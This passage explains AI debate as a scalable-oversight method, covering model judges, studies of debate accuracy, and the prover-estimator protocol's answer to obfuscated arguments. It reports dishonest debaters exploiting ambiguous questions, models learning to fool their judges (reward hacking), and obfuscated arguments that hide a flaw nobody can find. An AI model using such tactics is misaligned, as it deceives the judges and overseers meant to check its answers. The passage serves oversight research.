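Human judges are slow and expensive, so developers would probably use models to judge most debates in training. The results with model judges are mixed. In the trial by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4% but did not significantly improve the accuracy of most of the other models. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) found that a critic improved judgments of code and logic answers in three of five pairs of models. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting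 wrong answers and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

Ambiguous questions can also mislead judges in debates about common misconceptions. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024) examined 12 debates on TruthfulQA questions in which a model judge chose the wrong answer. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater adopted a reading that suited its answer. In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, however, models trained through debates on mathematics problems were less likely to learn to fool the model that judged them.

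### Obfuscated arguments

Some arguments are too long for any judge to read. In a recursive debate, one model splits its case into smaller claims and the other picks one to dispute. The first model then splits that claim, and so on until the dispute is down to a single step short enough for the judge to check.

Debate fails if a dishonest model builds a case whose flaw nobody can find, which researchers call an obfuscated argument. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with prime numbers. A small number such as 8,051 is easy to factor into 83 × 97, which shows that it isn't prime. For a number with hundreds of digits, a quick test can show that it isn't prime without finding its factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them on an ordinary computer. A dishonest debater can claim that such a number is prime, divide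 the possible factors into ten ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains one. Both debaters know from the quick test that at least one of the ten claims is false, but the honest one can't tell which to dispute. Rebutting the short false claim that the number is prime therefore requires an impossibly long search in this kind of debate.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a different protocol, in which the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw:

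1. One model, the prover, gives an answer and splits its case into smaller claims.
2. The other, the estimator, gives probabilities for the claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
3. The prover picks a claim and states whether its probability is too high or too low. It then splits that claim in the next round.
4. In the last round, human judgment settles the remaining claim.

The prover earns rewards for finding errors in the estimates. Suppose exactly one of ten claims is false and neither model knows which. The estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true while stating that they can't all be true. The prover will probably pick a true claim, for which the estimate is only 10 points too low. If it hides the flaw in the same way again, the error in the next round will be about 1 point. The prover therefore gains very little from hiding the flaw.

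The guarantee that a correct argument will win depends on two main assumptions. The honest prover must be able to answer every smaller claim that comes up, and the argument must be stable, meaning that small errors about the claims have little effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure stability with ρ. If each claim has at most a 5% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 5% × ρ chance of being wrong.

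For example, if two thirds of studies of a drug find that it works, ρ is 4 for the claim that most studies do, so the conclusion has at most a 20% chance of being wrong. If an argument needs ten claims to all be true, ρ is 10 and the limit rises to 50%. The case against smoking is probably quite stable, because several kinds of evidence support it independently. A long mathematical proof may not be stable, even if every step is correct.

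The protocol may reject a correct argument if it is unstable. An honest estimator can still stop a dishonest prover from winning on average, so the method errs on the side of caution. In July 2026 the researchers corrected an error in the main theorem caused by their original definition of stability.

The protocol also has practical drawbacks. The reward that the theorem guarantees for a correct argument shrinks with every level of splitting. With five levels, it is 1/4,096 if ρ is 4 and one millionth if ρ is 10, and the estimator's errors must be smaller than that. The limit on the estimator's computation grows roughly eightfold with each extra claim per round, so the prover can split its case into only a few claims at a time.

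The theorem also assumes that the human judge answers the last round's question correctly, so the protocol offers no protection if the judge has a misconception about it.
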